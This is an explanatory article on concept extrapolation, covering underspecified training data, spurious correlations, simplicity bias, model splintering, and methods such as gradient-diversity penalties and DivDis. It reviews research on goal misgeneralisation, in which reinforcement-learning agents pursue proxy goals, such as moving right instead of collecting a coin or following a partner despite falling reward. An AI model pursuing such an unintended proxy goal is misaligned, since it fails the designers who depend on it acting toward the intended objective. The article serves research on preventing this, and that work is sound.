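# Concept extrapolation: inferring a reward function for new environments from unlabelled data

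## Why training data can fit more than one goal

Concept extrapolation is a proposal in AI safety for what a machine-learning system should do when its training does not show which goal its designers intended. It applies when two goals, or two ways of sorting things, give the same results throughout the training data but different results in a new setting. Stuart Armstrong, Rebecca Gorman and colleagues at Aligned AI, a company in Oxford, developed most of it. They propose that the system should use unlabelled, unrewarded examples from the new setting to find where the goals differ, then either choose among them or act in a way that does reasonably well under several of them.

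Some basic terms come first. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. To build one, engineers collect examples, such as photographs, and attach to each a label, the correct answer. Training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The standard recipe, empirical risk minimisation, looks for the classifier $f$ with the smallest average error over $n$ labelled examples:

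$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is its label, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The formula has no term for why an answer is right, so two classifiers with the same average error score equally well even if they work differently.

A system that acts, such as a game-playing program, learns from rewards instead of labels. A reward function assigns a number to situations or actions. Training adjusts the system's policy, its rule for picking an action in each situation, to make the total reward large.

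In both cases the examples come from a training distribution, which describes which inputs appear and how often. The labelled or rewarded examples from it are the source data. After training, the system receives inputs from a test distribution, and unlabelled examples from that distribution are the target data. Good performance on the training distribution predicts good performance on the test distribution if the two are the same, but it may not if they differ.

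### Cows, camels and two perfect classifiers

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) described a thought experiment that researchers have used ever since. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A network trained on these photographs misclassifies a cow on a sandy beach, because it minimised its training error by "a simple cheat", sorting green landscapes from beige ones. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) used a stricter version in which every cow in the source data stands on grass and every camel on sand.

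| Photograph | In the source data? | Classifier that goes by the animal | Classifier that goes by the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Yes | Cow | Cow |
| Camel on sand | Yes | Camel | Camel |
| Cow on sand | No | Cow | Camel |
| Camel on grass | No | Camel | Cow |

Both classifiers label the source data perfectly, but they give opposite answers on the other half of the table. The animal is presumably the intended concept, which makes the background a rival concept. But someone who wanted to sort landscapes, and had chosen odd names for the classes, could have supplied the same photographs with the same labels.

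Data of this sort is underspecified, meaning that several classifiers fit it equally well. Lee and colleagues make this precise by considering the set of all classifiers whose average error on the source distribution is at most some small ε. With two classes, whenever two members of that set disagree, one of them must be wrong, so they can disagree on at most 2ε of the source distribution. If ε is 1%, any two of them agree on at least 98% of source images. But on target data where the four combinations are equally common, the animal and background classifiers disagree on 50%. Engineers normally check a classifier on labelled examples held back from training, but those examples also come from the source distribution, so both classifiers pass.

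A similar problem occurs with real photographs. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested a commercial image recogniser on photographs of cows. It labelled a cow on a pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included water and seashore and no animal. They also trained a classifier on wildlife photographs from fixed cameras. It misclassified 19% of images from camera sites it had trained on and 41% from new sites, although the species and region were the same. The background is probably not the only cause, because when they cropped the pictures to the animal, both error rates fell by more than half but the rate at new sites was still more than double the rate at familiar ones.

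### When some examples break the pattern, and when none do

In the original thought experiment, a few cows stand on sand, so the correlation between animal and background is an incomplete spurious correlation. It is spurious because nobody expects it to hold in future as it did in the past, and incomplete because some labelled examples break it.

Giving those exceptions more weight can help training distinguish the two classifiers. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 labelled photographs fit the pattern and 100 break it. A background classifier gets the 100 exceptions wrong, so its error is 10%. If engineers count each exception nine times, the exceptions weigh as much as the other 900 photographs, and the same classifier's error rises to 50%. The animal classifier's error stays at zero, so training now favours it strongly.

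Many remedies for spurious correlation build on this idea, but they need a way to find the exceptions. Usually a person has to label them. In the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), all but one of the correction methods require labels for the misleading feature. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) avoids the need for labels by grouping images that lie close together in the network's internal representation. Images with the same background tend to cluster there, so the method can pick out a minority such as camels on grass. Arjovsky and colleagues instead use differences between datasets. If 80% of cows stand on pasture in one country and 90% in another, a predictor that relies on the background has to change between countries, while one that relies on the animal's shape does not.

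These methods fail under complete spurious correlation, which *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) defines as a correlation of exactly 1 between the intended and rival concepts on the source distribution and less than 1 on the target distribution. The concepts agree on every source example, so there are no exceptions to reweight. Comparing countries does not help either, because if every cow in every country stands on grass, the background predicts the label as consistently as the animal does.

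Lee and colleagues tested this with images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle, where the vehicle was the intended concept. They tried two established methods, Group DRO, which trains for the group of examples with the worst results, and JTT, which gives extra weight to examples that a first network got wrong. When each digit always appeared with the same kind of vehicle in the source data, neither method beat random guessing on target data that mixed them freely. Neither method was designed for data without exceptions to the pairing, so the result is unsurprising, but it does show a limit of reweighting.

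Accuracy on data where a misleading correlation is reversed falls steadily as that correlation gets stronger in training. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation in which an object's shape predicts the label about 85% of the time in both training and testing. Its colour agrees with the label with probability p in training and 1 − p in testing. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.98, ordinary training approaches 99% accuracy on the training data, while accuracy on the reversed data falls to 14%. Relying on colour is correct by the standard of training accuracy, because at p = 0.98 colour predicts the training labels better than shape does.

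### Why networks settle on the easier feature

When two classifiers fit the training data equally well, average error does not distinguish between them. The training procedure determines which one results, because it reaches some solutions more readily than others. In neural networks, this often takes the form of simplicity bias, a tendency to use whichever feature is easiest to learn.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect on data where the researchers controlled how hard each feature was. A feature was simple if one straight cut separated the classes, and complex if the boundary needed several straight pieces. Either kind was enough for a perfect score, and a large network could have used all the features, which would have made it more robust. But the networks used only the simple feature. Scrambling that feature reduced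 their accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the complex ones had no effect. The same thing happened with one simple feature and 249 complex ones.

Another version of the test used 50,000 images that each stacked a digit and a vehicle. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard network designs all relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle. One of the four reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the vehicle to use, so it could learn the harder feature.

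More data of the same kind does not help, because a million more photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand would fit both classifiers as well as the first thousand did. The networks also had enough examples to learn the harder features. When Shah, Tamuly and colleagues removed the simple feature from their synthetic data, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the complex features perfectly. Training several networks independently and pooling their answers did not solve the problem, since each found the same simple feature. In one experiment, the bias lowered accuracy even on the source distribution. The simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy and the complex features allowed 100%, but the networks stayed near 95%.

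Shah, Tamuly and colleagues built these datasets to make the effect visible, and they only conjecture that it holds widely. A further hypothesis is that the misleading feature is usually the simple one. This seems right for the cow photographs, where a patch of green is surely easier to detect than the outline of a cow. With text, it is harder to guess in advance which feature a model will use. In a LessWrong post, *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a language model learned to tell Spanish computer code from English prose. When given Spanish prose and English code, it sorted them by language.

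### The chest-drain case

The best-known real example comes from radiology. A pneumothorax is air around the lung that can make the lung collapse. The common treatment is a chest drain, a thin tube that shows up on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain.

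The radiologist then marked which of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had drains, and 80% did. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues scored the network by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random diseased X-ray above a random healthy one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.87 overall, in line with published results, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, and patients with a drain are already being treated, so the network did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

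The classifier had evidently learned something about the disease as well as about drains, since its AUC of 0.77 without drains is well above chance. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) therefore goes further than this evidence supports in saying that the classifier "was acting as a chest drain detector". Untreated cases may also be harder to see, which would explain some of the gap. Still, *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) supports the drain explanation. It found that pneumothorax classifiers performed significantly differently on men and women, and that the difference was no longer significant once the test set had equal shares of drains for both sexes.

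The correlation between chest tubes and pneumothorax was strong but incomplete, which made the problem possible to find and repair. If every pneumothorax in the collection had come with a chest tube, the radiologist's review of errors would not have revealed this pattern, because the test set would have had no exceptions either. In *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays for detection of missed pneumothorax*, Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020) built a system that first outlines the lungs and then examines the patches most likely to contain a pneumothorax. It performed about equally well on x-rays with and without chest tubes.

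Such cases may be more common than benchmark results suggest. Models that do better on familiar data usually do better on shifted data too, which makes it seem that few features help on one and hurt on the other. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that this pattern can be an artefact of averaging over very mixed test examples, much as an average concealed the drain problem.

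### From wrong labels to wrong goals

For an agent, the counterpart of a rival classification is a rival reward function. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, define goal misgeneralisation as follows. Let $R$ be the true reward function, $\mathcal{E}$ the training environments and $\mathcal{E}'$ the new ones. Write $\pi^R$ for a policy that makes the expected value of $R$ as large as possible. An agent with policy $\pi$ undergoes goal misgeneralisation if there is some other reward function $R'$ for which

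$$\text{in } \mathcal{E}: \quad \pi \approx \pi^{R} \ \text{ and } \ \pi \approx \pi^{R'}$$

$$\text{in } \mathcal{E}': \quad \pi \approx \pi^{R'} \ \text{ but } \ \pi \not\approx \pi^{R}$$

In the training environments, the agent's behaviour fits maximising $R$ and maximising $R'$ equally well. In the new environments, it still fits maximising $R'$ but no longer fits maximising $R$. In the video game the paper is named after, $R$ rewards collecting a coin and $R'$ rewards reaching the right-hand end of the level, where the coin always was during training. The definition concerns only behaviour, so an agent can meet it without representing a goal internally.

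*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from a loss of competence. An agent earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it learns to follow a partner that knows the order. At test time the partner visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still steers skilfully around obstacles, but it keeps following the partner while its reward becomes more and more negative, which is goal misgeneralisation. When the experimenters instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is a loss of competence. Loss of competence is usually less harmful, since an agent that does nothing or moves at random ends with a reward of about 0 or 1.

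This failure also differs from a wrongly written reward, which is often called specification gaming. If the designers had rewarded the agent for staying close to its partner, its behaviour at test time would have been what they rewarded, and the remedy would have been to correct the reward function. But they rewarded only correct visits, so the reward function had no error to correct.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation. The training environments must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended reward in training but not in new environments. Almost any realistic task meets both conditions, so the goal an agent learns depends largely on which is easier to learn. A few training examples where the proxy and the intended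 reward differ may not be enough to change the result. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around that corner. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line. When they then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the intended goal was to reach yellow objects or to reach lines, and the agent's training rewards fit both goals.

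## What concept extrapolation asks for, and what unlabelled data adds

In the maze, the yellow gem and the red line separated colour and shape, which had always gone together in training. Armstrong called this kind of event model splintering in 2020. It happens when features that always occurred together no longer do, and a concept that depended on them becomes unclear. Franklin and colleagues illustrate it with the definition of death. Before the twentieth century, death meant that the heart had stopped. This was easy to check, and the other signs of death came with it, such as permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Then medicine advanced, and a patient whose heart had stopped could be up and about the next day. An AI police officer that still used the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients.

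Defining death as a stopped heart used to work because the people whose hearts had stopped were the same people whose brains had died, so nobody needed to decide which of the two mattered. Doctors now generally go by brain death and use "clinical death" for a stopped heart. If someone learned to rebuild a damaged brain, the definition would have to change again.

Concept extrapolation responds to such a break by extending the concept to the new environment while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. When the concept is a goal, a preference or a reward function, Franklin and colleagues call this value extrapolation. *Value generalisation 2*, a 2026 restatement of the programme, explains why values are the harder case. Observation can test an empirical concept, and a system that only predicts events can drop any concept it no longer needs. If it models the world atom by atom, for example,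 it may have no use for the concept "human". But a system whose goals concern humans still needs some version of that concept, and no measurement shows which extension of it is right.

In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), the podcast host Daniel Filan asked Armstrong whether the idea covers small changes as well as new laws of physics. Armstrong placed them all on one continuum, with a car in a new colour at the easy end because it is obviously still a car. Further along the continuum, an old concept can split into more than one new concept. Temperature once meant how hot or cold a day felt. That idea has since split into a quantity in physics, the derivative of energy with respect to entropy, and the sensation itself.

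### A notation for splintering

Armstrong wanted a notation that could express any change of this kind. In his 2020 version, a model has three parts:

$$M = (F, E, Q)$$

$F$ is the set of features, the quantities the model refers to. $E$ is the set of environments, the combinations of feature values the model covers. $Q$ is a probability distribution that gives the probability of some feature values when others are known.

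One example is a gas in a container, with its pressure $P$, volume $V$, temperature $T$ and amount $n$ as the features. The environments are ordinary rooms and tubes. $Q$ comes from the ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, where $R$ is a constant, so any three of the features determine the fourth.

A second model, $M^*$, describes the same gas as atoms bouncing around, so its features are their positions and velocities. Comparing the two requires a translation $q$, which takes each arrangement of atoms to the pressure, volume, temperature and amount that instruments would show. Many arrangements give the same readings. Through this translation, the atomic model implies probabilities for the readings too:

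$$Q^*_0(A \mid B) = Q^*\big(q^{-1}(A) \mid q^{-1}(B)\big)$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are sets of readings, and $q^{-1}(A)$ is the set of atomic arrangements that produce a reading in $A$. The last step is to compare $Q^*_0$ with the original $Q$.

If the two distributions match, the atomic model adds detail without correcting anything, which Armstrong calls a pure refinement. Usually they differ a little. For one mole of gas at 300 kelvin in a one-litre flask, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 24.6 atmospheres, whatever the gas. The van der Waals equation, which accounts for the size of molecules and the attraction between them, gives about 25.2 for helium and 22.1 for carbon dioxide. The pressure therefore depends on the kind of gas, a feature the first model didn't include.

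A mismatch like this corrects a prediction, but it does not yet make a goal ambiguous. For that, Armstrong considers a reward function $R$ that someone wrote in terms of the old features. A version $R^*$ in terms of the new features is acceptable if it gives the same values wherever the old model applied:

$$R^*(e^*) = R(q(e^*))$$

where $e^*$ is an environment in the new model. The reward function has splintered if several simple versions pass this test but disagree in environments that only the new model covers.

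The definition of death shows how much freedom this leaves. Let $h$ be 1 if a patient's heart has stopped and 0 otherwise, and let $b$ be 1 if the brain has died and 0 otherwise. A system that counts deaths could use $h$, $b$, or any mixture $\alpha h + (1-\alpha) b$. While $h$ and $b$ were always equal, every mixture gave the same count. During a heart transplant, $h = 1$ and $b = 0$, so the mixture equals $\alpha$. Since $\alpha$ can be any number, the system could even count the operation as minus one death, by using $\alpha = -1$.

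The definition depends heavily on the word "simple". The rule "count deaths, except for the next patient's" also agrees with every past case, so without a preference for simple versions, every reward function would splinter at every moment. Armstrong left open how to measure simplicity and how much disagreement should count.

The comparison also has to go back to the training data each time. Suppose all the red objects in training were cubes, and an agent that could see only colour learned to count red objects. If it later becomes able to see shape and starts from its current goal, it will find no ambiguity, because that goal is defined by colour. It has to look at the original examples again to see that the designers may have meant cubes.

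Armstrong told Filan that he built the notation to be certain that every change of world model, however strange, could be expressed in one language, but he did not know "whether it is useful except as a thinking tool". The notation is so general that one can easily write down toy worlds where extrapolation succeeds and others where it is hopeless. In his view, which kind the real world resembles is far more a question for experiment than for theory.

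In mathematics, a category is a collection of objects together with the maps between them. *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models*, a more critical commentary, argues that little can follow from Armstrong's category until someone specifies what its objects and maps represent. It also notes that later posts drop the environments $E$. *Generalised models*, which keeps only $F$ and $Q$, treats two models joined by a suitable map as consistent descriptions of the same underlying reality. It then aims to allow for imperfect correspondences, which the gas example needs whenever the pressures differ.

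### The machine-learning version

Daniels and colleagues keep the term model splintering but state the problem without this apparatus. Let $C$ be the intended concept, written as a rule that gives the right label for every input $x$. Every source label matches $C(x)$, and the target data come from a different distribution, $p_T$. The task is to use both sets of data to produce a classifier $f$ that follows $C$ on the target distribution, which means making this error small:

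$$\varepsilon_T(f) = \Pr_{x \sim p_T}\big[f(x) \neq C(x)\big]$$

This is the probability that $f$ gives the wrong answer on a random target example. To estimate it, an engineer would run $f$ on a sample of target examples and count the mistakes, but this requires the right answers, which the target data do not include. The error on source data can't be used instead, since the animal and background classifiers both have zero error there.

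The engineer can, however, measure without labels how often two classifiers disagree. Call this share $r$. Since one of the two must be wrong each time, their errors on the target distribution satisfy

$$\varepsilon_T(f_1) + \varepsilon_T(f_2) \geq r$$

For the animal and background classifiers, $r$ is 50%, so at least one of them has an error of 25% or more. An engineer can learn this from unlabelled photographs without looking at them, but can't learn from them which classifier is the bad one.

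Daniels and colleagues therefore replace the original task with an intermediate one, which they call diverse generalisation. They suppose a complete spurious correlation among several concepts, $C_1, \dots, C_k$, of which $C_1$ is the intended one. The share of target examples on which the concepts disagree is the mix rate. The aim is to train $k$ classifiers, one for each concept, with the smallest total error:

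$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \Pr_{x \sim p_T}\big[f_i(x) \neq C_{\pi(i)}(x)\big]$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the true matching between classifiers and concepts, which nobody knows in advance. One classifier should sort the photographs by animal and the other by background, but it doesn't matter which classifier does which.

This total is no easier to measure than the first error, since every term still compares a prediction with a right answer that the target data lack. Diverse generalisation is easier in that it only requires a good set of candidate concepts, whereas the original task required knowing which concept the designers meant, and the data do not contain that information. A small number of labelled target examples can then identify the right candidate. If the classifiers are accurate, one correctly labelled photograph of a cow on sand is enough to choose between animal and background. Daniels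 and colleagues also allow for cases where the intended concept is a combination of the learned ones.

### How unlabelled images narrow the candidates

The definition takes the concepts $C_1, \dots, C_k$ as given, but an algorithm has to find them. Armstrong explained to Filan how unlabelled data help, using images that each contain two handwritten digits. In the source data, a zero above a zero has the label "zero" and a one above a one has the label "one". People see two features here, the top digit and the bottom digit. A network receives only pixels, so any piece of either digit can serve as a feature. The upper left curve of the top zero is enough to get the label right, and so is its upper right curve. Armstrong said there are hundreds of such features.

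Many classifiers fit the source data even in a much simpler version of the problem. Suppose each digit has only a left half and a right half, and each of the four halves in an image can come from a zero or a one. There are then $2^4 = 16$ kinds of image. The source data include labels for only two of them, the double zero and the double one. A classifier can give either label to each of the other 14, so $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ classifiers fit the source data perfectly.

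Most of the differences between these classifiers never matter, because they concern images that never occur. How many differences do matter depends on the target data:

| Unlabelled images, besides double zeros and double ones | What varies separately | Classifiers that still give different answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 1 |
| A zero above a one, and a one above a zero | Top digit and bottom digit | 4 |
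| Left halves from one digit with right halves from the other, in both positions | Left halves and right halves | 4 |
| All 14 other mixtures | All four halves | 16,384 |

In the second row, one of the four classifiers classifies by the top digit and another by the bottom digit. The third outputs "one" only if both digits are ones, and the fourth outputs "one" if either digit is. The last two combine the first two, so a system that has learned the top-digit and bottom-digit classifiers has what it needs to construct the others.

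In the third row, the source data and their labels are the same, but the useful candidates are different. The division of the images into top and bottom comes partly from human habits of seeing. The algorithm has to get it from target images in which the top and bottom digits differ. Armstrong said he had not thought of unlabelled data in this way until he and his colleagues tried to build working image classifiers.

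The last row shows that if every feature varies independently, the target data rule out no candidates and the list becomes unmanageable. The method therefore works best when features form a few large groups that vary independently of each other, as animals and backgrounds do. It is much less clear whether human values divide so neatly.

### Why the target data cannot show which concept was meant

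In another of Armstrong's examples, the source data are pictures of faces in which every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every unsmiling face has "sad". The target data include smiling faces with "sad" on them and unsmiling faces with "happy", so an algorithm can discover that expression and text are separate features.

As with the cow photographs, designers with different aims could supply the same labels. One team might want a program that reads expressions, and another a program that reads the text. If both teams also collected the same unlabelled pictures from the new setting, an algorithm would receive identical input from each and could not give both what they want. More unlabelled pictures would not change this.

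The choice between concepts has to draw on something else. A person could label a few of the disputed pictures, the designers could build in a preference for some kinds of concept over others, or an agent could act in a way that does reasonably well under both concepts. Armstrong regards asking a person as a stopgap for present systems. He thinks getting the right concept onto the list of candidates is one of the bigger challenges, and that most of the problem is solved once it is there.

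### Ordinary training and a full Bayesian prior

Ordinary training does not use the target data and returns one classifier, without showing that an equally good one would have answered differently. *Value generalisation 2* calls this naive generalisation, in which the system extends its existing category unchanged. In what the post calls guided generalisation, people watch the system and correct it when it goes wrong. That can keep a product working, but people still have to judge each new case.

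A Bayesian learner starts from the opposite end. It begins with a list of hypotheses and a prior, which is a probability for each hypothesis before any data arrive. It then updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. For two hypotheses $h_1$ and $h_2$ and data $D$,

$$\frac{P(h_1 \mid D)}{P(h_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid h_1)}{P(D \mid h_2)} \times \frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}$$

Let $h_1$ be "the label depends on the background" and $h_2$ "the label depends on the animal". Both predict every source label perfectly. Unlabelled photographs are equally likely under both, provided that the designers' intention doesn't affect which photographs turn up, so the first fraction on the right is always 1. If the learner starts with odds of nine to one for the background, because green and beige are simpler to describe than cows and camels, it still has those odds after a million unlabelled photographs.

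So the choice between hypotheses depends entirely on the prior, which someone had to write. Armstrong told Filan that having a prior ahead of time is "a bit of a cheat in this case". He accepts that a good extrapolation should look Bayesian in retrospect. But a Bayesian learner needs its hypotheses at the start, including those about features nobody has noticed yet, and finding the missing feature is the hard part. However, a learner that already had both hypotheses could predict that they would disagree about a cow on sand, and could ask for help.

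Filan gave an example of why it is difficult to do without a prior altogether. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, grows longer almost every day, so nearly every day is new in one respect. If someone has always wanted a high bank balance, their past behaviour fits both wanting it high for ever and wanting it high only until the blockchain reaches a certain length, and low after that.

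Armstrong agreed that model splintering, in this sense, happens constantly and that the space of possible extrapolations is huge and growing. But he denied that the space of acceptable extrapolations grows with it. He argued against the sudden reversal by citing its complexity, the way other human values behave, and what people would say if asked. Filan called this a prior over potential concepts, and Armstrong answered in the same terms. Concept extrapolation therefore relies less on a prior, because candidates that nobody listed beforehand can be found using the target data, but it still needs some prior to exclude absurd ones.

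### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

A simpler precaution is novelty detection, also called out-of-distribution detection. The system measures how far each new input lies from the source data and raises an alarm when the distance is large. But the concepts don't always disagree on unfamiliar inputs. A photograph of a cow on grass at night may look very unlike the source data, yet the animal classifier and the background classifier both call it a cow, so the alarm serves no purpose. A detector that looks for unfamiliar parts would also miss a cow on sand, where the classifiers disagree, because the animal and the background both appear many times in the source data. Daniels and colleagues mention the first problem when they consider using such detectors to estimate the mix rate. They note that the detector would have to avoid flagging examples that come from a new domain but on which the concepts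 still agree.

An alarm can still be valuable, because a system that detects an unfamiliar situation can stop or call a person. *Value generalisation 2* treats this detection as the first step of human-like generalisation. The second is to work out which features of the situation matter, and the third is to weigh them and reach a verdict. The post illustrates a failure at the second step with an old joke in which Plato supposedly defined a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken. When the chicken was described to Claude 5 Fable, a language model from Anthropic, as a small, pale and stupid fellow whom Diogenes held by the neck, the model classified the fellow as clearly human and even recommended using a chicken instead. This is one informal trial, but it shows how a sensible verdict can follow from the wrong list of features.

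Rival classifiers can help with the second step, because the examples they disagree on point to the features at issue. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated a well-known, probably apocryphal story about a military tank detector that had learned to detect the weather instead of tanks. They trained an image classifier on pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days, and the classifier separated the two perfectly. It failed on unlabelled pictures with a weaker link between tanks and brightness. In a random sample of 30, most of the pictures on the "tank" side of its ranking had no tank.

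Their algorithm then used the unlabelled pictures to produce a second classifier. Leask and colleagues looked for the pictures on which the two classifiers disagreed most strongly, and found that the most extreme picture in each direction was enough to show how they differed. The first classifier had relied on brightness, while the second looked for tanks and could replace it. Leask and colleagues gave sample pictures but no error rates or description of the algorithm, so their demonstration doesn't show how to train a second classifier that disagrees with the first in a useful way.

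## Producing rival hypotheses by training models to disagree

The simplest way to get a second classifier is to train the same network again from a different random start. Engineers often train several networks this way and pool their answers as an ensemble. Pooling cancels errors that vary from one network to the next, but not errors that all the networks share. Simplicity bias causes shared errors because it pulls every run towards the same easy feature.

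Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, measured this with collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a colour photograph. Each picture came from one of two classes, and in the training data all four matched the label. They trained 32 networks from different random starts, then tested them on collages where only one picture still matched. When that picture was the digit, the best network scored 99.7%. For each of the other three, the best network scored between 50% and 51.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Four standard techniques for making networks more robust did not raise any of those three scores above 55%.

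Shah, Tamuly and colleagues found that ensembles did help when several features were equally simple. Even then, the networks may not separate the features. Lee and colleagues independently trained networks on a task with three input features and found that they all relied on roughly the same even mixture of the three.

ACE, Aligned AI's Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, belongs to a family of methods that train several classifiers to fit the source labels and penalize them for being too similar. The methods differ mainly in how they measure similarity, and each measure works best for a particular relation between the concepts.

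### Penalising aligned gradients

Teney and colleagues compare what the classifiers are sensitive to. A shared network $f$ turns each input into a list of numbers $h$, and small classifiers $g_1, g_2, \dots$ each make a prediction from $h$. The gradient $\nabla_h g(h)$ lists how much a classifier's score changes when each number in $h$ changes slightly, so its large entries show what the classifier relies on. The similarity of two classifiers at $h$ is the dot product of their gradients:

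$$\delta_{1,2}(h) = \nabla_h g_1^{*}(h) \cdot \nabla_h g_2^{*}(h)$$

The star means that only the score of the top class counts. Training then minimises

$$\sum_i \mathcal{R}(g_i \circ f) + \lambda \sum_{i \neq j} \sum_k \delta_{i,j}(h^k)$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the error on the labelled data, $h^k$ is the list of numbers for the $k$-th training example, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

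Suppose $h$ has two entries, one for the animal and one for the background. Two classifiers that rely on the background might both have the gradient (0, 1), so the dot product of their gradients is 1. If one of them switches to relying on the animal, its gradient becomes (1, 0) and the dot product falls to 0. Both still fit the source labels, but their predictions diverge as inputs move away from the training examples.

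The penalty brought out all four pictures in the collages:

| Picture that still matches the label | Best of 32 ordinary networks | Best of 32 with the penalty | Best of 96 with the penalty | Network trained with only that picture informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 99.7% | 95.6% | 95.8% | 99.7% |
| House number | 50.0% | 81.8% | 84.7% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 51.2% | 69.2% | 71.7% | 77.4% |
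| Colour photograph | 50.1% | 61.1% | 61.7% | 68.7% |

Teney and colleagues picked the best classifier in each case by its score on the test data. Their results therefore show that the collection contained a useful classifier, but not how to find it without test labels. The researchers treat choosing a classifier as a separate step, which could use a small labelled sample from the new setting or an expert's inspection.

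The gains were smaller on real photographs. One test used pictures of six activities in unfamiliar places, such as climbing on ice after training on climbing on rock. The best of 64 models improved from 64.9% to 67.1%, but a simpler penalty on the size of the gradients reached 67.0%. On objects in four visual styles, the best model improved from 82.9% to 84.2% on average. Teney and colleagues also tested a model selected on one of these styles on a different dataset, where its AUC was 0.80, against 0.75 without their penalty, so selecting on test data does not explain the whole improvement.

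The method needs no target data, which makes it easy to apply. Lee and colleagues describe it as using target data, but the penalty applies only at training examples. The drawback is that the method has no information about which features will later stop being correlated. For example, one classifier could use the left half of a digit and another the right half. If $h$ is the pixels, their gradients don't overlap and the penalty is zero, although both classifiers still rely on the digit. Teney and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with the number of models. With too few, one model may mix the intended feature with a misleading one. With too many, several models may each learn a fragment of the intended feature.

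In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) later tested the penalty with only two classifiers, on images that each joined two digits. It either lowered accuracy or barely reduced the reliance on the easier digit. They suggested that gradients can be at right angles in many ways while the classifiers still use the same information. They also noted that more classifiers might have done better, since Teney and colleagues used up to 96.

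### DivDis: making the answers independent

Lee and colleagues use the unlabelled target data to define what counts as different. Their method, DivDis (short for "Diversify and Disambiguate"), trains one network with several heads, separate output layers that each give a prediction. All the heads learn the source labels. On the target data, the method pushes each pair of heads towards statistical independence, so that knowing one head's answer gives no information about the other's.

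They considered simply rewarding disagreement, but a head could satisfy that by giving the opposite of another head's answer on every target image. The two heads would always disagree while relying on the same feature. DivDis therefore penalises mutual information, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MI}}(f_i, f_j) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p_i(a)\,p_j(b)}$$

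Here $p(a,b)$ is the share of target examples on which head $i$ outputs $a$ and head $j$ outputs $b$, while $p_i(a)$ and $p_j(b)$ are the shares for each head separately. With a logarithm to base 2, the result is in bits. Two heads that each output "cow" half the time share one bit of information if they always agree or always disagree, and none if they agree exactly half the time.

A head that answered "cow" for every target image would also share no information with the others. To prevent this, DivDis adds a term $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}$, which penalises a head if its overall proportions of answers stray from an expected proportion, usually that of the source labels. The full loss is

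$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{xent}}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MI}}(f_i, f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}(f_i)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{xent}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong source labels and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights.

To choose a head after training, DivDis sorts the target examples by how strongly the heads disagree, obtains labels for the top few, and keeps the head that gets most of them right. Labelling randomly chosen examples also works, but many of the labels go to images on which the heads agree.

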